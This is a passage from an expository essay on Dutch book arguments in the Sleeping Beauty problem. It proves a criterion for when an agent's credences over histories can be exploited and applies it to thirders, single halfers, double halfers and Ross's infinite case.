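The condition on p ensures that at least one strict requirement enters the sum. Otherwise the sum would give 0 ≥ 0, which is true. Border's full statement also allows equations as requirements, but the Dutch book proof doesn't need them.

For the difficult half, Border suggests rescaling x. If all the entries of Ax are positive, multiplying x by a large enough number makes them all at least 1. This replaces the strict inequalities with weak ones, for which a theorem from Julius Farkas's 1902 paper supplies the weights. Farkas's theorem has a geometric proof. Sums of non-negative multiples of a matrix's columns form a closed cone. For any point outside the cone, a flat surface separates the point from the cone, and the coefficients of that surface are the weights.

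In *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem* (2019), Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann verified a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their proof uses the simplex algorithm, which either finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints or detects that there are none.

### Proof of the criterion

The unknowns are the bookmaker's payoffs b(c), one for each history. A Dutch book has to meet two kinds of requirement:

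- For each populated world v, −B(v) > 0.
- For each observation i, the sum of q(c|i) × b(c) over the histories with observation i is at least 0.

The requirements of the first kind make her lose in every populated world, and those of the second kind make her accept every contract. By Motzkin's theorem, the requirements together have no solution exactly when there are nonnegative weights that cancel all the unknowns, with a positive weight on at least one requirement of the first kind. Let k(v) be the weight on the requirement for world v and L(i) the weight on the requirement for observation i.

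Each unknown b(c) appears in only two requirements. In the one for its world it has coefficient −1, and in the one for its observation i it has coefficient q(c|i). It therefore cancels exactly when

L(i) × q(c|i) = k(w(c)).

Suppose first that there is no Dutch book. Then there are weights that satisfy this equation for every c. Dividing all the weights by the sum of the k(v) preserves the equation and turns k into a probability distribution m. Fix an observation i and sum the equation over all the histories that have it. The left side is L(i), because the credences at i sum to 1. The right side is the sum of m(w(c)), which is M(i). So L(i) equals M(i), and the equation is the condition in the theorem.

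Now suppose some m satisfies the condition. Setting k(v) = m(v) and L(i) = M(i) gives weights that cancel every unknown. By Motzkin's theorem, the requirements have no solution, so there is no Dutch book.

The second half of the proof has a simple meaning in terms of money. Average the agent's totals over the worlds, using m as the probabilities. Grouping the histories first by world and then by observation gives

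sum of m(v) × B(v) over worlds = sum of M(i) × (expected gain at i) over observations.

If she accepts every contract, no expected gain on the right is negative, so the average on the left isn't negative either. This means her totals cannot all be negative. Lehman and Kemeny's result for ordinary bets rests on the same reasoning, except that here each observation is weighted by the number of times it is expected to occur.

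Either result of the test is easy to check. A list of weights proves that an agent is safe, and a list of payoffs proves that she is exploitable, because anyone can confirm that she would accept each contract and then add up her losses.

### What the weights mean

The theorem requires only that some suitable m exists. Such an m shows that the agent's credences are consistent. She need not believe m, although it is natural to read it as her prior, that is, her credences about the world before she made any observations.

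Sometimes there are many witnesses. Suppose the researchers show Beauty the coin whenever she wakes, and she makes no bets at any other time. When she sees Heads, only one history is possible, and she gives it credence 1. When she sees Tails, she gives 1/2 to each of the two days. Every m passes the test, including one that gives Heads a weight of 1/100, because none of her bets requires her to compare the two worlds. We therefore can't infer from her bets how likely she thinks each world is.

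A witness can also differ from the agent's beliefs. Suppose Beauty doesn't see the coin, and on waking she has credence 3/5 in the Heads history and 1/5 in each Tails history. In the only witness, Heads has weight 3/4. M is then 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/4, and dividing the weights by 5/4 gives her credences. Even if she knows that the coin is fair, the bookmaker cannot turn the difference between 3/4 and 1/2 into a sure profit as long as she bets only when she wakes.

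Suppose she can also bet on Sunday. The Sunday observation occurs exactly once in each world, so M is 1 there and m must equal her Sunday credences. If her Sunday credence in Heads is 1/2, m(Heads) must be 1/2, but her waking credences require it to be 3/4, so a bookie can exploit her. He could not if her Sunday credence in Heads were 3/4. Any observation that occurs exactly once in every world fixes the witness m in this way, and the verdicts on thirders and halfers depend on this constraint.

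Conversely, every probability distribution m over the worlds is a witness for some credence policy, since one can calculate credences from m wherever M(i) is positive. Like the ordinary Dutch book argument, the theorem leaves the agent free to choose her opinions about the world. Once m is fixed, however, she cannot choose how to divide her credence among the histories of a world that has positive weight.

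### Books that never gain and sometimes lose

The theorem does not constrain credences after an observation i when M(i) is 0. Suppose Beauty is certain on Sunday that the coin will land Heads. The researchers show her the coin when she wakes, and if it shows Tails, she has credence 9/10 that it is Monday. She passes the test, because the m that gives Heads a weight of 1 satisfies every equation. The observation "I see Tails" occurs only in a world with weight 0, so the equations allow her any credences after it.

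The bookmaker can still take advantage of them. When she sees Tails, he offers a contract that wins her $1 if it is Monday and loses her $3 if it is Tuesday. Her expected gain is $0.90 − $0.30 = $0.60, so she accepts on both days and loses $2 in total. If the coin landed Heads, she receives no offer and her total is $0, so she may lose money and cannot make any.

A *weak Dutch book* is an acceptable plan for which B(v) is never positive in a populated world and is negative in at least one. There is no weak Dutch book against q if and only if some m satisfies the equations of the theorem and gives positive weight to *every* populated world.

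The proof needs only a small change to the list of requirements. For each populated world, −B(v) now has to be at least 0. A new requirement, that the sum of −B(v) over all populated worlds be strictly positive, ensures a loss in at least one of them.

Give the strict requirement the weight s. It is the only strict one, so Motzkin's theorem makes s positive. The unknown b(c) now cancels when

L(i) × q(c|i) = s + k(w(c)).

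The right side is positive for every populated world, whatever k is. Rescaling it so that the weights of the worlds sum to 1 gives an m that is positive everywhere. Conversely, given such an m, let s be its smallest value and let k(v) be m(v) − s. These weights cancel all the unknowns, so there is no weak book. Border includes a related theorem, proved by Stiemke in 1915, that also has strictly positive weights.

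If m is positive everywhere, so is M(i). The equations then determine the agent's credences at every observation, and she gives every history some credence. This extends the requirement philosophers call *regularity*, that an agent should give positive probability to everything she considers possible. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) proves the ordinary counterpart: if no regular probability function agrees with an agent's credences, there are bets at her own prices that never gain and sometimes lose.

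A weak book is less convincing evidence of a fault than a full one, because some weak books depend on the agent accepting bets to which she is indifferent. If Beauty is certain of Heads, she has no reason to accept or refuse a Sunday contract that loses her $10 on Tails and pays nothing on Heads. If the bookmaker adds a cent to persuade her, she gains a cent on Heads and the book fails. The contract she accepts on seeing Tails doesn't have this weakness, since she expects to gain 60 cents from it.

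### Assumptions behind the test

Which contracts an agent accepts depends on her decision theory as well as her credences, and the acceptability condition assumes CDT. An agent who follows EDT also considers what her choice indicates about her other choices, so she accepts different contracts and the list of requirements changes. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two ways of choosing in such games, each of which pairs a rule for forming beliefs with a decision theory. One combines a generalized form of thirding with CDT, and the other combines a generalized form of double halving with EDT.

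The agent must also value money in proportion to its amount, because otherwise we could not tell from her expected gain in dollars whether she accepts. Her total must be the sum of what she gains and loses at each history, or B(v) would not equal it.

The bets within each history have to draw on a *common purse*. When Beauty bets on Monday, she treats a dollar gained or lost on Tuesday as equal to one gained or lost now. This assumption is plausible for one person with one bank account, and for several people betting on behalf of the same charity. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, likewise consider a population's combined losses in each state of the world, in an argument against Bayesian learners who work from a mistaken model. Conitzer describes a Beauty for whom the assumption fails, because the researchers pay her in chocolate as soon as she acts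 and she cares only about the very near future. A combined loss over Monday and Tuesday therefore does not count as a loss to her on either day.

Accepting or declining a bet must change only her bank balance, not how often she wakes or what she observes later. Otherwise, the set of histories would depend on her policy, and so would M(i). In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider a wider class of games in which a player's acts can determine which information sets she reaches.

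Finally, the proof requires finitely many histories. If an observation recurs forever in a world with positive weight, M(i) is infinite. The agent would have to give the same credence to infinitely many histories, and such credences cannot add up to 1. Her total payoff from infinitely many bets may not be well defined either.

### Sure loss and the best policy

The test has consequences for policies as well as credences. One can judge a policy *ex ante*, before anything happens, by its expected payoff.

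Suppose an agent may decline any bet, and declining all of them leaves her with 0 in every world. A policy that loses money in every populated world has a negative expected payoff under any prior over those worlds, so declining every bet is better. Therefore, a policy that is ex ante optimal under at least one prior never guarantees a loss.

Conitzer uses this argument to show that a class of agents is safe from Dutch books. He requires the same offer at indistinguishable histories. He also assumes that the agent knows from the start, and remembers, which bets she will face at each observation, and that her bets don't affect her later situations or the outcomes of other bets. Under these conditions, the bets form an *additive game*, in which the total payoff is a sum over histories and each term depends only on the world and the act at that history.

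In additive games, the theorem gives a closer link between credences and good policies. Suppose q has a witness m. Let g(c, a) be the amount that act a contributes at history c, and let a(i) be the act that the policy assigns to observation i. Using m as the prior, the policy's expected payoff is

sum over observations of M(i) × (sum of q(c|i) × g(c, a(i)) over the histories with observation i).

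At each observation, a causal decision theorist chooses the act that maximizes the inner sum. Acts at different observations contribute to separate terms, and M(i) does not depend on her choices, so she also maximizes the whole sum. Her policy is therefore ex ante optimal under m. Conitzer proved this for the case in which m gives the true probabilities of the coin toss. In that case, her credences follow the thirder's formula.

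The converse holds too. If there is a Dutch book against an agent, the bookmaker can improve its terms slightly so that she strictly prefers to accept every contract. Her policy then loses in every case, so it is not optimal under any prior. An agent who follows CDT is therefore unexploitable exactly when there is a single prior under which her choices are ex ante optimal in every additive game.

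That prior may be a poor one, so an agent who can't be Dutch-booked can still choose badly. Conitzer describes a game in which Beauty chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays $3 if the coin landed Heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed Tails. He uses the game to show that a halfer who follows CDT can choose the worse policy. An agent who can't be Dutch-booked can make the same mistake.

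Beauty is unexploitable if she has credence 3/4 in Heads on Sunday and, on waking, 3/5 in the Heads history and 1/5 in each Tails history, because m(Heads) = 3/4 fits all of these credences. With these credences, she expects $1.80 from Left (3/5 × $3) and $0.80 from Right (2/5 × $2) when she wakes, so she chooses Left.

| Policy | Payoff on Heads | Payoff on Tails | Average if m(Heads) = 3/4 | Average if the coin is fair |
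|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | $3 | $0 | $2.25 | $1.50 |
| Always Right | $0 | $4 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Left is the better policy if the chance of Heads is 3/4. If the coin is fair, choosing Left costs her 50 cents on average. She is then wrong about the coin, but a bookmaker who knows no more than she does cannot turn her mistake into a certain profit. Refusing every bet is an even simpler way to avoid a certain loss and still do badly. An agent who declines to pay $4 for a ticket that pays $10 on a fair coin toss gives up an average of $1.

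When the total payoff is not the sum of separate payoffs for each decision, even correct credences can lead to a suboptimal policy. In Conitzer's game *Three Awakenings*, Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time, with no coin toss. She receives $200 if she always presses Left, $300 if she presses Right once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times.

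Conitzer supposes she expects to make the same choice on both of the other days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right today as well raises her payoff from nothing to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right today, and she reasons the same way on the other days, so she ends up with $100. Nobody disputes what her credences should be, since she has no reason to favor any of the three days.

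Conitzer then adds a biased coin to the game. With probability 99%, it lands Heads and Beauty plays *Three Awakenings* as before. If it lands Tails, she receives $100 each time she presses Left. With the correct credence of 99% in Heads, she still presses Right every time and earns $99 on average. If she had credence 99% in Tails, she would press Left every time and earn $201 on average, but Conitzer considers that credence clearly incorrect. He concludes that, at least under CDT, the payoff from a set of credences is not in general a reliable guide to whether they are correct.

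## Which measures over histories pass the test

A bookmaker cannot exploit an agent if one probability distribution m over the worlds fits her credences at every observation. Thirders, single halfers and double halfers each have a general rule for dividing credence among histories, so we can test each rule by finding which m it requires. All three rules start from the same probabilities for the worlds but differ in how much of a world's probability they give to each history in it.

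### Three rules for weighting histories

Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, which is 1/2 for both Heads and Tails. Let N(w) be the number of wakings in w during the experiment, and let N(w, i) be the number of those wakings at which Beauty has observation i. Each rule gives every history a weight. To find her credence in a history, Beauty divides its weight by the total weight of the histories that share her observation.

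Thirders use the *counting measure*, which gives every history the full weight of its world, P(w). When Beauty wakes, each of the three possible histories has weight 1/2, so each has credence 1/3.

Single halfers divide a world's weight P(w) equally among all its N(w) wakings, whatever Beauty observes at them, so each history has weight P(w)/N(w). The Heads history has weight 1/2 and each Tails history has weight 1/4, which gives Beauty a credence of 2/3 in Heads when she knows it is Monday.

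Double halfers divide a world's weight only among the wakings at which Beauty has her present observation, so a history has weight P(w)/N(w, i). On waking, this gives the same weights as the single halfer's rule. But the observation "It is Monday" occurs only once in each world, so each Monday history has weight 1/2, and her credence in Heads is 1/2.

Tewolde and colleagues define two of these rules for game trees, in which a complete path through the tree plays the part of a world. Under *generalized thirding*, a player's credence in a node is the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to its information set. In the notation used here, this is

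q(c|i) = P(w(c)) / (sum of P(w) × N(w, i) over all worlds).

Under *generalized double halving*, her credence in a path is its probability divided by the probability of reaching the information set at least once. She then splits this credence equally among the nodes on the path that belong to the set:

q(c|i) = P(w(c)) / (N(w(c), i) × sum of P(w) over the worlds where i occurs).

The two formulas agree if no observation occurs twice in the same world, because N(w, i) is then always 0 or 1.

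Philosophers who study *anthropic reasoning*, which is inference from one's own existence and position, have other names for the same rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, an agent reasons as if she were chosen at random from all the observer-moments (brief stretches of someone's experience) in her world. This gives the single halfer's weights. The *self-indication assumption* first multiplies each world's probability by N(w), the number of observer-moments it contains. Self-sampling then divides by N(w), which leaves P(w) for each observer-moment, so the two assumptions together give the counting measure.

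| Weight of a history | Sleeping Beauty | Anthropic reasoning | Game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(w) | Thirding | Self-sampling with self-indication | Generalized thirding, or "consistency" |
| P(w)/N(w) | Single halfing | Self-sampling alone | – |
| P(w)/N(w, i) | Double halfing | Full non-indexical conditioning | Generalized double halving, or "z-consistency" |

The names in quotation marks come from Piccione and Rubinstein. The name *full non-indexical conditioning* comes from *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. An agent who follows this rule asks how likely each world was to contain someone with exactly her present experience.

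In practice, this rule nearly agrees with thirding. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she sees one of K equally likely patterns of light on the ceiling. The pattern she sees had probability 1/K of occurring in the Heads world and 2/K − 1/K² in the Tails world, where she wakes twice. Her credence in Heads is therefore 1/(3 − 1/K). This is 1/2 if there is only one pattern, 2/5 if there are two and very close to 1/3 if there are a thousand. Real wakings differ in many small details, so the rule gives 1/2 only if the researchers can make the wakings exactly alike. The double halfer's results below assume that they can.

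### The witness for each position

Suppose Beauty has credence p in Heads on waking and divides the rest equally between the two Tails histories. If the witness gives Heads a weight of h, her credences in the Heads history and in either Tails history must be in the ratio h to 1 − h. So p / ((1 − p)/2) = h/(1 − h), which gives

h = 2p / (1 + p).

A credence of 1/3 in Heads requires h = 1/2, and a credence of 1/2 requires h = 2/3. On Sunday, or when she knows it is Monday, her observation occurs exactly once in each world, so h must equal her credence in Heads.

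| Position | m(Heads) required on Sunday | Required on waking | Required on a known Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Single halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Thirders pass because their credences all require the same witness. A single halfer's credences during the experiment also share a witness, which gives heads probability 2/3. They conflict only with her credence on Sunday, so the bookmaker needs a bet placed outside the experiment. That bet can be placed on Sunday, or on Wednesday if her credence has returned to 1/2 by then.

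A double halfer's credences conflict on Monday morning. When she wakes, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday must be 2/3, but after she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2. The bookmaker can therefore exploit her without any bet on Sunday.

These results assume that Beauty maximizes the expected value of her bets. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) considers that assumption a mistake, but he reaches the same conclusion without it. If Beauty uses a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, she is safe from Dutch books over time if she is a thirder but not if she is a halfer.

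### A Dutch book for each kind of halfer

In Draper and Pust's Dutch book, a bookie sells a single halfer two bets at prices she considers exactly fair. If the amounts are slightly different, she strictly prefers to accept both bets.

| | Heads | Tails | Single halfer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −14 | +16 | +1 |
| Known Monday | +11 | −19 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | −3 | |

Her expected gain on Monday is 2/3 × 11 − 1/3 × 19 = $1. Thirders and double halfers again decline the Monday contract.

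The bookmaker betting against a double halfer goes through the experiment with Beauty and takes the same drug. He offers one contract every time they wake and another when they learn that it is Monday.

| | Heads | Tails | Double halfer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking, Monday | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| Known Monday | −11 | +15 | +2 |
| Waking, Tuesday | asleep | −8 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | |

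A thirder refuses the waking contract because its expected value for her is 1/3 × $10 − 2/3 × $8 = −$2. A single halfer accepts it but refuses the Monday contract, because she expects to lose about $2.33 on it. So neither is sure to lose.

We can see how much freedom the bookmaker has by replacing the numbers with letters. Let the waking contract win a on Heads and lose b on Tails, and let the Monday contract lose c on Heads and win d on Tails. A double halfer accepts both if a is at least b and d is at least c. She loses in both worlds if a is less than c and d is less than 2b. The bookmaker therefore needs

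b ≤ a < c ≤ d < 2b,

and the amounts 8, 10, 11, 15 and 16 satisfy this. If Beauty took the waking contract only once on Tails, the last term would be b instead of 2b, and no amounts would work.

Hitchcock's Dutch book compares a double halfer's credences before and after a night's sleep. In the present book, by contrast, both offers come on Monday, and Beauty stays awake and forgets nothing between them. Conditionalizing on the fact that it is Monday would have raised her credence in Heads to 2/3, but it stays at 1/2, and the bookmaker profits from the difference. A double halfer who follows EDT avoids the loss by refusing the waking contract.

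### Wakings at which nothing is at stake

The single halfer's rule is also odd in that N(w) counts every waking in the experiment, even those at which Beauty knows she has no decision to make.

Suppose the researchers also wake Beauty on Tuesday after Heads, but hang a sign in the room for that awakening only, reading "No bets today". When she sees no sign, she must be at one of the original three histories. But N(Heads) has risen from 1 to 2, so the weight of the Heads history falls from 1/2 to 1/4. All three histories now have the same weight, so the single halfer's credence in Heads is 1/3.

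If the researchers instead add k wakings with a sign after Tails, her credence in Heads when she sees no sign is (k + 2)/(k + 4).

| Added wakings with a sign | Single halfer's credence in Heads without a sign |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| 1 after Heads | 1/3 |
| 8 after Heads | 1/10 |
| 2 after Tails | 2/3 |
| 96 after Tails | 49/50 |

The added wakings don't change how often Beauty bets or what any bet pays, so they don't change which policy is best ex ante. One contract wins her $1 on Heads and loses her $2 at each Tails waking without a sign. Always accepting it loses $1.50 on average. But with 96 added wakings after Tails, a single halfer who sees no sign expects to gain 94 cents, so she accepts. The other two rules avoid this problem because they depend only on N(w, i), which the added wakings don't change.

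Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, uses a similar case against a recent defence of single halfing (also called Lewisian halfing). Wolfgang Schwarz proposed in 2025 that Beauty should choose, on Sunday, the updating rule that will make her credences most accurate on average. If several later moments could be the next at which she applies the rule, she averages over all of them. In Ackermans's case, Beauty wakes on a million days after Tails. The researchers erase her memory each time, but from the third day on they tell her the day as soon as she wakes. On a waking when she doesn't know the day, Schwarz's principle gives her a credence of about 0.999998 in Heads. The single halfer's rule gives the same credence, since k is 999,998.

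Ackermans also shows that Schwarz's principle makes Beauty's credence in Heads depend on when she takes the memory-erasing drug. If she takes it on Monday night only after Tails, the principle gives 1/2. If she takes it that night however the coin landed, it gives 1/3. If she takes it after every waking, as in Elga's description, it gives 3/7. In this last case she wakes on Wednesday with no memory of the experiment and updates from her Sunday credences once more, so Wednesday counts in the average even though she never confuses it with Monday or Tuesday.

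A single halfer might reply that irrelevant wakings shouldn't count. She then has to specify her *reference class*, the set of moments that do count. If it contains only moments with her present observation, N(w) becomes N(w, i) and she is a double halfer.

She could also enlarge the reference class to include Sunday evening, so that Heads contains two moments and Tails contains three. Her credence in Heads is then 3/5 on Sunday and 3/7 on waking, and both require m(Heads) = 3/5. More generally, if every history counts, the witness is the distribution proportional to P(w)/N(w), so no bookmaker can exploit her. But she has to give up the credence of 1/2 both on Sunday and on waking, and on Sunday she must have a credence of 3/5 that a fair coin will land Heads, even if the researchers haven't tossed it yet.

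### Conitzer's two coins

Double halfers have trouble with an example in which Beauty wakes on both days and sees a different fair coin each time, without knowing which coin it is. Conitzer uses it against the *Halfer Rule*, Briggs's name for the instruction to give zero credence to the worlds that the evidence excludes and rescale the rest. The rule gives each world the same credence as the double halfer's measure does.

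On Sunday, Beauty's credence that the two coins land the same way is 1/2. When she wakes and sees Heads, she learns how one fair coin landed, which is no evidence about whether the other matches it. But the Halfer Rule leaves three worlds, HH, HT and TH, with equal credence, and the coins match only in HH, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees Tails.

Beauty therefore knows on Sunday that her credence in a match will be 1/3 at every waking, yet her credence on Sunday is 1/2. This violates van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, under which someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow should have that credence today. Thirders also seem to violate the principle in the original problem. Conitzer considers their case less serious because a thirder's credence in Heads falls only when she is awake, and she sleeps through Tuesday after Heads, whereas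 in the two-coin example she always wakes on both days.

After Beauty sees the coin, Conitzer has the researchers tell her what day it is. Suppose she saw Heads and it is Monday. Only HH and HT remain, so the Halfer Rule returns her credence in a match to 1/2. The same happens whatever she saw and whichever day it is. Her credence moves from 1/3 to 1/2 within a few minutes, with no sleep or drugs in between, and she knew in advance that it would.

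A bookmaker can turn this into a sure profit with two contracts, both of which a double halfer considers fair.

| | Coins match | Coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| When she sees the coin | −2.00 | +1.00 |
| When she learns the day | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Total for that day | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If Beauty follows CDT, she accepts both contracts and loses 50 cents every day. The book needs no bet on Sunday, and she is certain to lose even if she cares only about how much money she makes today.

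A halfer can answer by giving up the Halfer Rule. Conitzer suggests that she instead use the single halfer's rule, which treats her present waking as chosen at random from all the wakings in her world. Each of the four worlds contains two wakings, so every history has the same weight and her credence in a match stays at 1/2.

Conitzer tests this answer with a variant in which the researchers wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed Heads. He argues that any halfer should now give HH, HT and TH a credence of 1/3 each, since the only reason to favor HH is that it contains more wakings, and that is how thirders reason. The single halfer's rule does give 1/3 to each. But on seeing Heads in the original version, she had credence 1/2 in HH, and the only difference is that the researchers also woke her on Tails days. Conitzer calls this dependence on the Tails wakings unappealing, though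 he accepts that the rule is a sensible way to generalize halfing. A thirder has credence 1/2 in HH in both versions.

*To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* presents a related objection to double halfers, based on the Monty Hall problem. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. Beauty wakes only on Monday if it is behind Door 1, only on Tuesday if it is behind Door 2, and on both days if it is behind Door 3. Either kind of halfer has credence 1/3 in Door 3 on waking.

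Learning that it is Monday rules out Door 2, and learning that it is Tuesday rules out Door 1. In either case, a double halfer's credence in Door 3 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so she makes the mistake of a Monty Hall contestant who thinks that opening a losing door improves the chances of the door she first chose. A single halfer's credence stays at 1/3, because Door 3 loses half its weight when she learns the day. A thirder's credence is 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. The two contracts in the table above also exploit the double halfer here if we replace "coins match" with "the prize is behind Door 3".

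*To sleep, perchance* takes the example as a reason to prefer single halfing to double halfing, but it also describes a problem from Michael Titelbaum that affects both. Suppose Beauty tosses the coin herself on Monday, and on Tuesday, if she wakes, she tosses another that has no effect. A halfer who hasn't learned the day has credence 1/2 that it is Monday and the toss will land Heads. She also has credence 1/4 that it is Tuesday, when the toss has a 1/2 chance of landing Heads. So her credence that today's fair coin will land Heads is 5/8.

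### Beauty's dreams

Ackermans argues that single halfers contradict their own principles if Beauty dreams. Suppose that early on Monday and again early on Tuesday, she has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming. The dreams occur however the coin landed, and during them she can't tell which morning it is.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. While she dreams, Beauty has no evidence about the coin that she lacked on Sunday. Lewis defended halfing on the principle that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. By that principle, her dreaming credence in Heads is 1/2.
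2. She can't exclude the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed Heads, so some of that 1/2 belongs to this possibility. Her credence that it is Monday and the coin landed Heads is some number x below 1/2.
3. When the researchers wake her, she rules out Tuesday after Heads. Single halfers accept conditionalization for evidence of this kind, since they use it when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credence in Heads becomes x/(x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2.

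If the two mornings are equally likely and independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and her waking credence is 1/3.

The witness calculation gives the same result. The dream occurs twice in each world, so m(Heads) must equal her dreaming credence in Heads, just as it must equal her Sunday credence. The bookmaker can replace Hitchcock's $15 Sunday bet with a $7.50 bet in each dream, and a halfer with credence 1/2 both in the dream and on waking still loses $5.

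One objection is that Beauty may conditionalize on evidence only if she could have learned the opposite instead. When she wakes, she can rule out that the coin landed Heads and today is Tuesday, but she could never learn that this is so, because she would be asleep. Ackermans replies with a case in which you know that it is June but have no idea of the date. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it landed Heads, unless today is June 1. Five seconds later, you are alive. Conditionalization lowers your credence in Heads to 1/31. The restriction that would defend the halfer's answer leaves it at 1/2, even though you would be dead in most of the cases where the coin landed Heads.

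A single halfer can also object that the original Beauty has no dreams. To make this objection, the halfer has to say that credences should depend on the steps by which Beauty reached her evidence as well as on the evidence itself. Remembering a dream gives Beauty no information about the coin, so anyone who thinks that credences should depend only on evidence must give the same answer with dreams and without them.

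Ackermans develops this answer for her by repairing Schwarz's principle. Beauty now averages accuracy only over moments that she can't tell apart, so Wednesdays and labelled wakings no longer affect her credences. The repaired principle gives 1/2 on waking if she doesn't dream and 1/3 if she does. Ackermans considers this the best available defence of single halfing but doubts that it is stable. If Beauty cares on Sunday about the accuracy of her credences immediately after she wakes, she should presumably also care about their accuracy once she learns that it is Monday. If she counts both equally and measures inaccuracy by squared error, her waking credence in Heads will be about 0.42.

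That figure depends on the choice of measure and the equal weighting. A halfer can also refuse to look more than one update ahead, but she would still have to explain why Beauty should become a thirder after a dream that gives her no information.

### Infinitely many histories

Thirders have passed every test so far, but their rule can fail if there are infinitely many worlds. Jacob Ross raised this problem in 2010. *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (Weatherson 2013) quotes the rule, which Ross called the Generalised Thirder Principle. It requires Beauty's credence in each hypothesis to be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it is true. The counting measure gives the same result when we add up the histories in each world.

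Ross's example borrows from the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected payoff. The researchers toss a fair coin until it lands Heads. If this takes n tosses, they wake Beauty 2ⁿ times.

| Number of tosses | Chance | Wakings | Chance × wakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

The thirder must have the same credence in each of infinitely many rows. These credences add up to 0 if each is 0, and to infinity otherwise. *Countable additivity*, a standard rule of probability, requires them to add up to 1, so she can't satisfy it while having the same credence in every row.

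Each world contains only finitely many wakings, but M(i), the expected number of times Beauty has her waking observation, is infinite. Infinitely many worlds don't cause the problem by themselves. If the researchers woke her n times instead of 2ⁿ, M(i) would be 2, and a thirder could have credence n/2ⁿ⁺¹ in each row.

A halfer keeps her credences at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The bookmaker can still take advantage of her. On Sunday, he offers a contract on which she loses $3 if there was one toss and wins $6 if there were two. At every waking, he offers one on which she wins $1 if there was one toss and loses $2 if there were two. She considers both fair.

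| | One toss | Two tosses | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −3 | +6 | 0 |
| All wakings | +2 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −2 | 0 |

This is a weak Dutch book. The bookmaker can construct one like it from any two rows whose waking credences differ, provided that Beauty's Sunday credences match the chances. If her credences are countably additive, they must differ between at least two rows, so she is always open to a weak Dutch book under that condition.

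*To sleep, perchance* also describes a Dutch book against Beauty if she instead gives up countable additivity and has a credence of 0 in every row. An agent sees five numbers one at a time, each produced independently in a way that gives every particular number credence 0. Before each, she can pay $1 for a bet that returns $2 if the next number is larger than all those she has seen. Whatever those were, she is certain that the next will be larger, so she always accepts.

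Suppose 120 such agents share a bank account, and each sees the same five numbers in a different one of the 120 possible orders. They pay $600 in total. The bet on the largest number wins in all 120 orders, the bet on the second largest in half, the bet on the third largest in a third, and so on. They win at most 120 + 60 + 40 + 30 + 24 = 274 bets and receive at most $548, so they are sure to lose at least $52.

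Another way out is to accept 1/3 in the original problem but reject the general principle. Weatherson tried this in 2011. Ross replied in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity* that the attempt fails, and Weatherson later agreed that his argument had equivocated. His new argument relies on two weaker claims, that Beauty's credences in the hypotheses should equal their chances given that this is her first waking, and that the same holds given that this is her last. Together these imply 1/3 in the original problem.

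Weatherson's claims don't determine the credences when Tails leads to three wakings. The general principle gives Heads a credence of 1/4 there, but Weatherson points out that his claims also allow 1/5 for the Heads history and 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5 for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday after Tails. He doesn't recommend these credences, and they fail the Dutch book test because they treat histories in the same world unequally.

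| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Tails, Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Gain from the contract | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |

The contract has an expected gain of 0, and Beauty loses $1 in either world. Anyone who accepts 1/3 because of Dutch books therefore cannot use Weatherson's way out. If Sunday credences equal the chances, the same test requires the general principle in every finite case.

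Ross concluded that an agent in his example faces a rational dilemma, in which she cannot be fully rational whatever she believes. *To sleep, perchance* accepts that there is a dilemma but denies that thirding creates it. Suppose two groups of scientists have each used Ross's procedure to set a number of days to keep Beauty in mildly unpleasant conditions. She has chosen one group but doesn't know either number. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to the other group, and she accepts, since she has no reason to prefer either number. The first group then reveals its number, and the judge lets her switch back if she serves twice that long. The number is finite, while her expected sentence with the other group is infinite, so she accepts again. She will now serve twice as long as if she had refused both offers.

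Beauty makes both trades before the experiment begins, when thirders and halfers have the same credences. She loses because the expected number of days is infinite and she dislikes each additional day as much as the last. If her dislike of a longer sentence had an upper limit, she could refuse the second trade, but the counting measure would still have no finite total.

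## How the settlement of bets determines the safe measure

Halpern's Dutch book against thirders works only if the waking bet pays once per experiment, however often Beauty accepts it. If the bet pays every time, thirders are safe and halfers are exploitable. Who is exploitable may therefore depend only on the payment rule and have no bearing on what Beauty should believe. We can check this by adding the payment rule to the theorem.

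### Settlement weights

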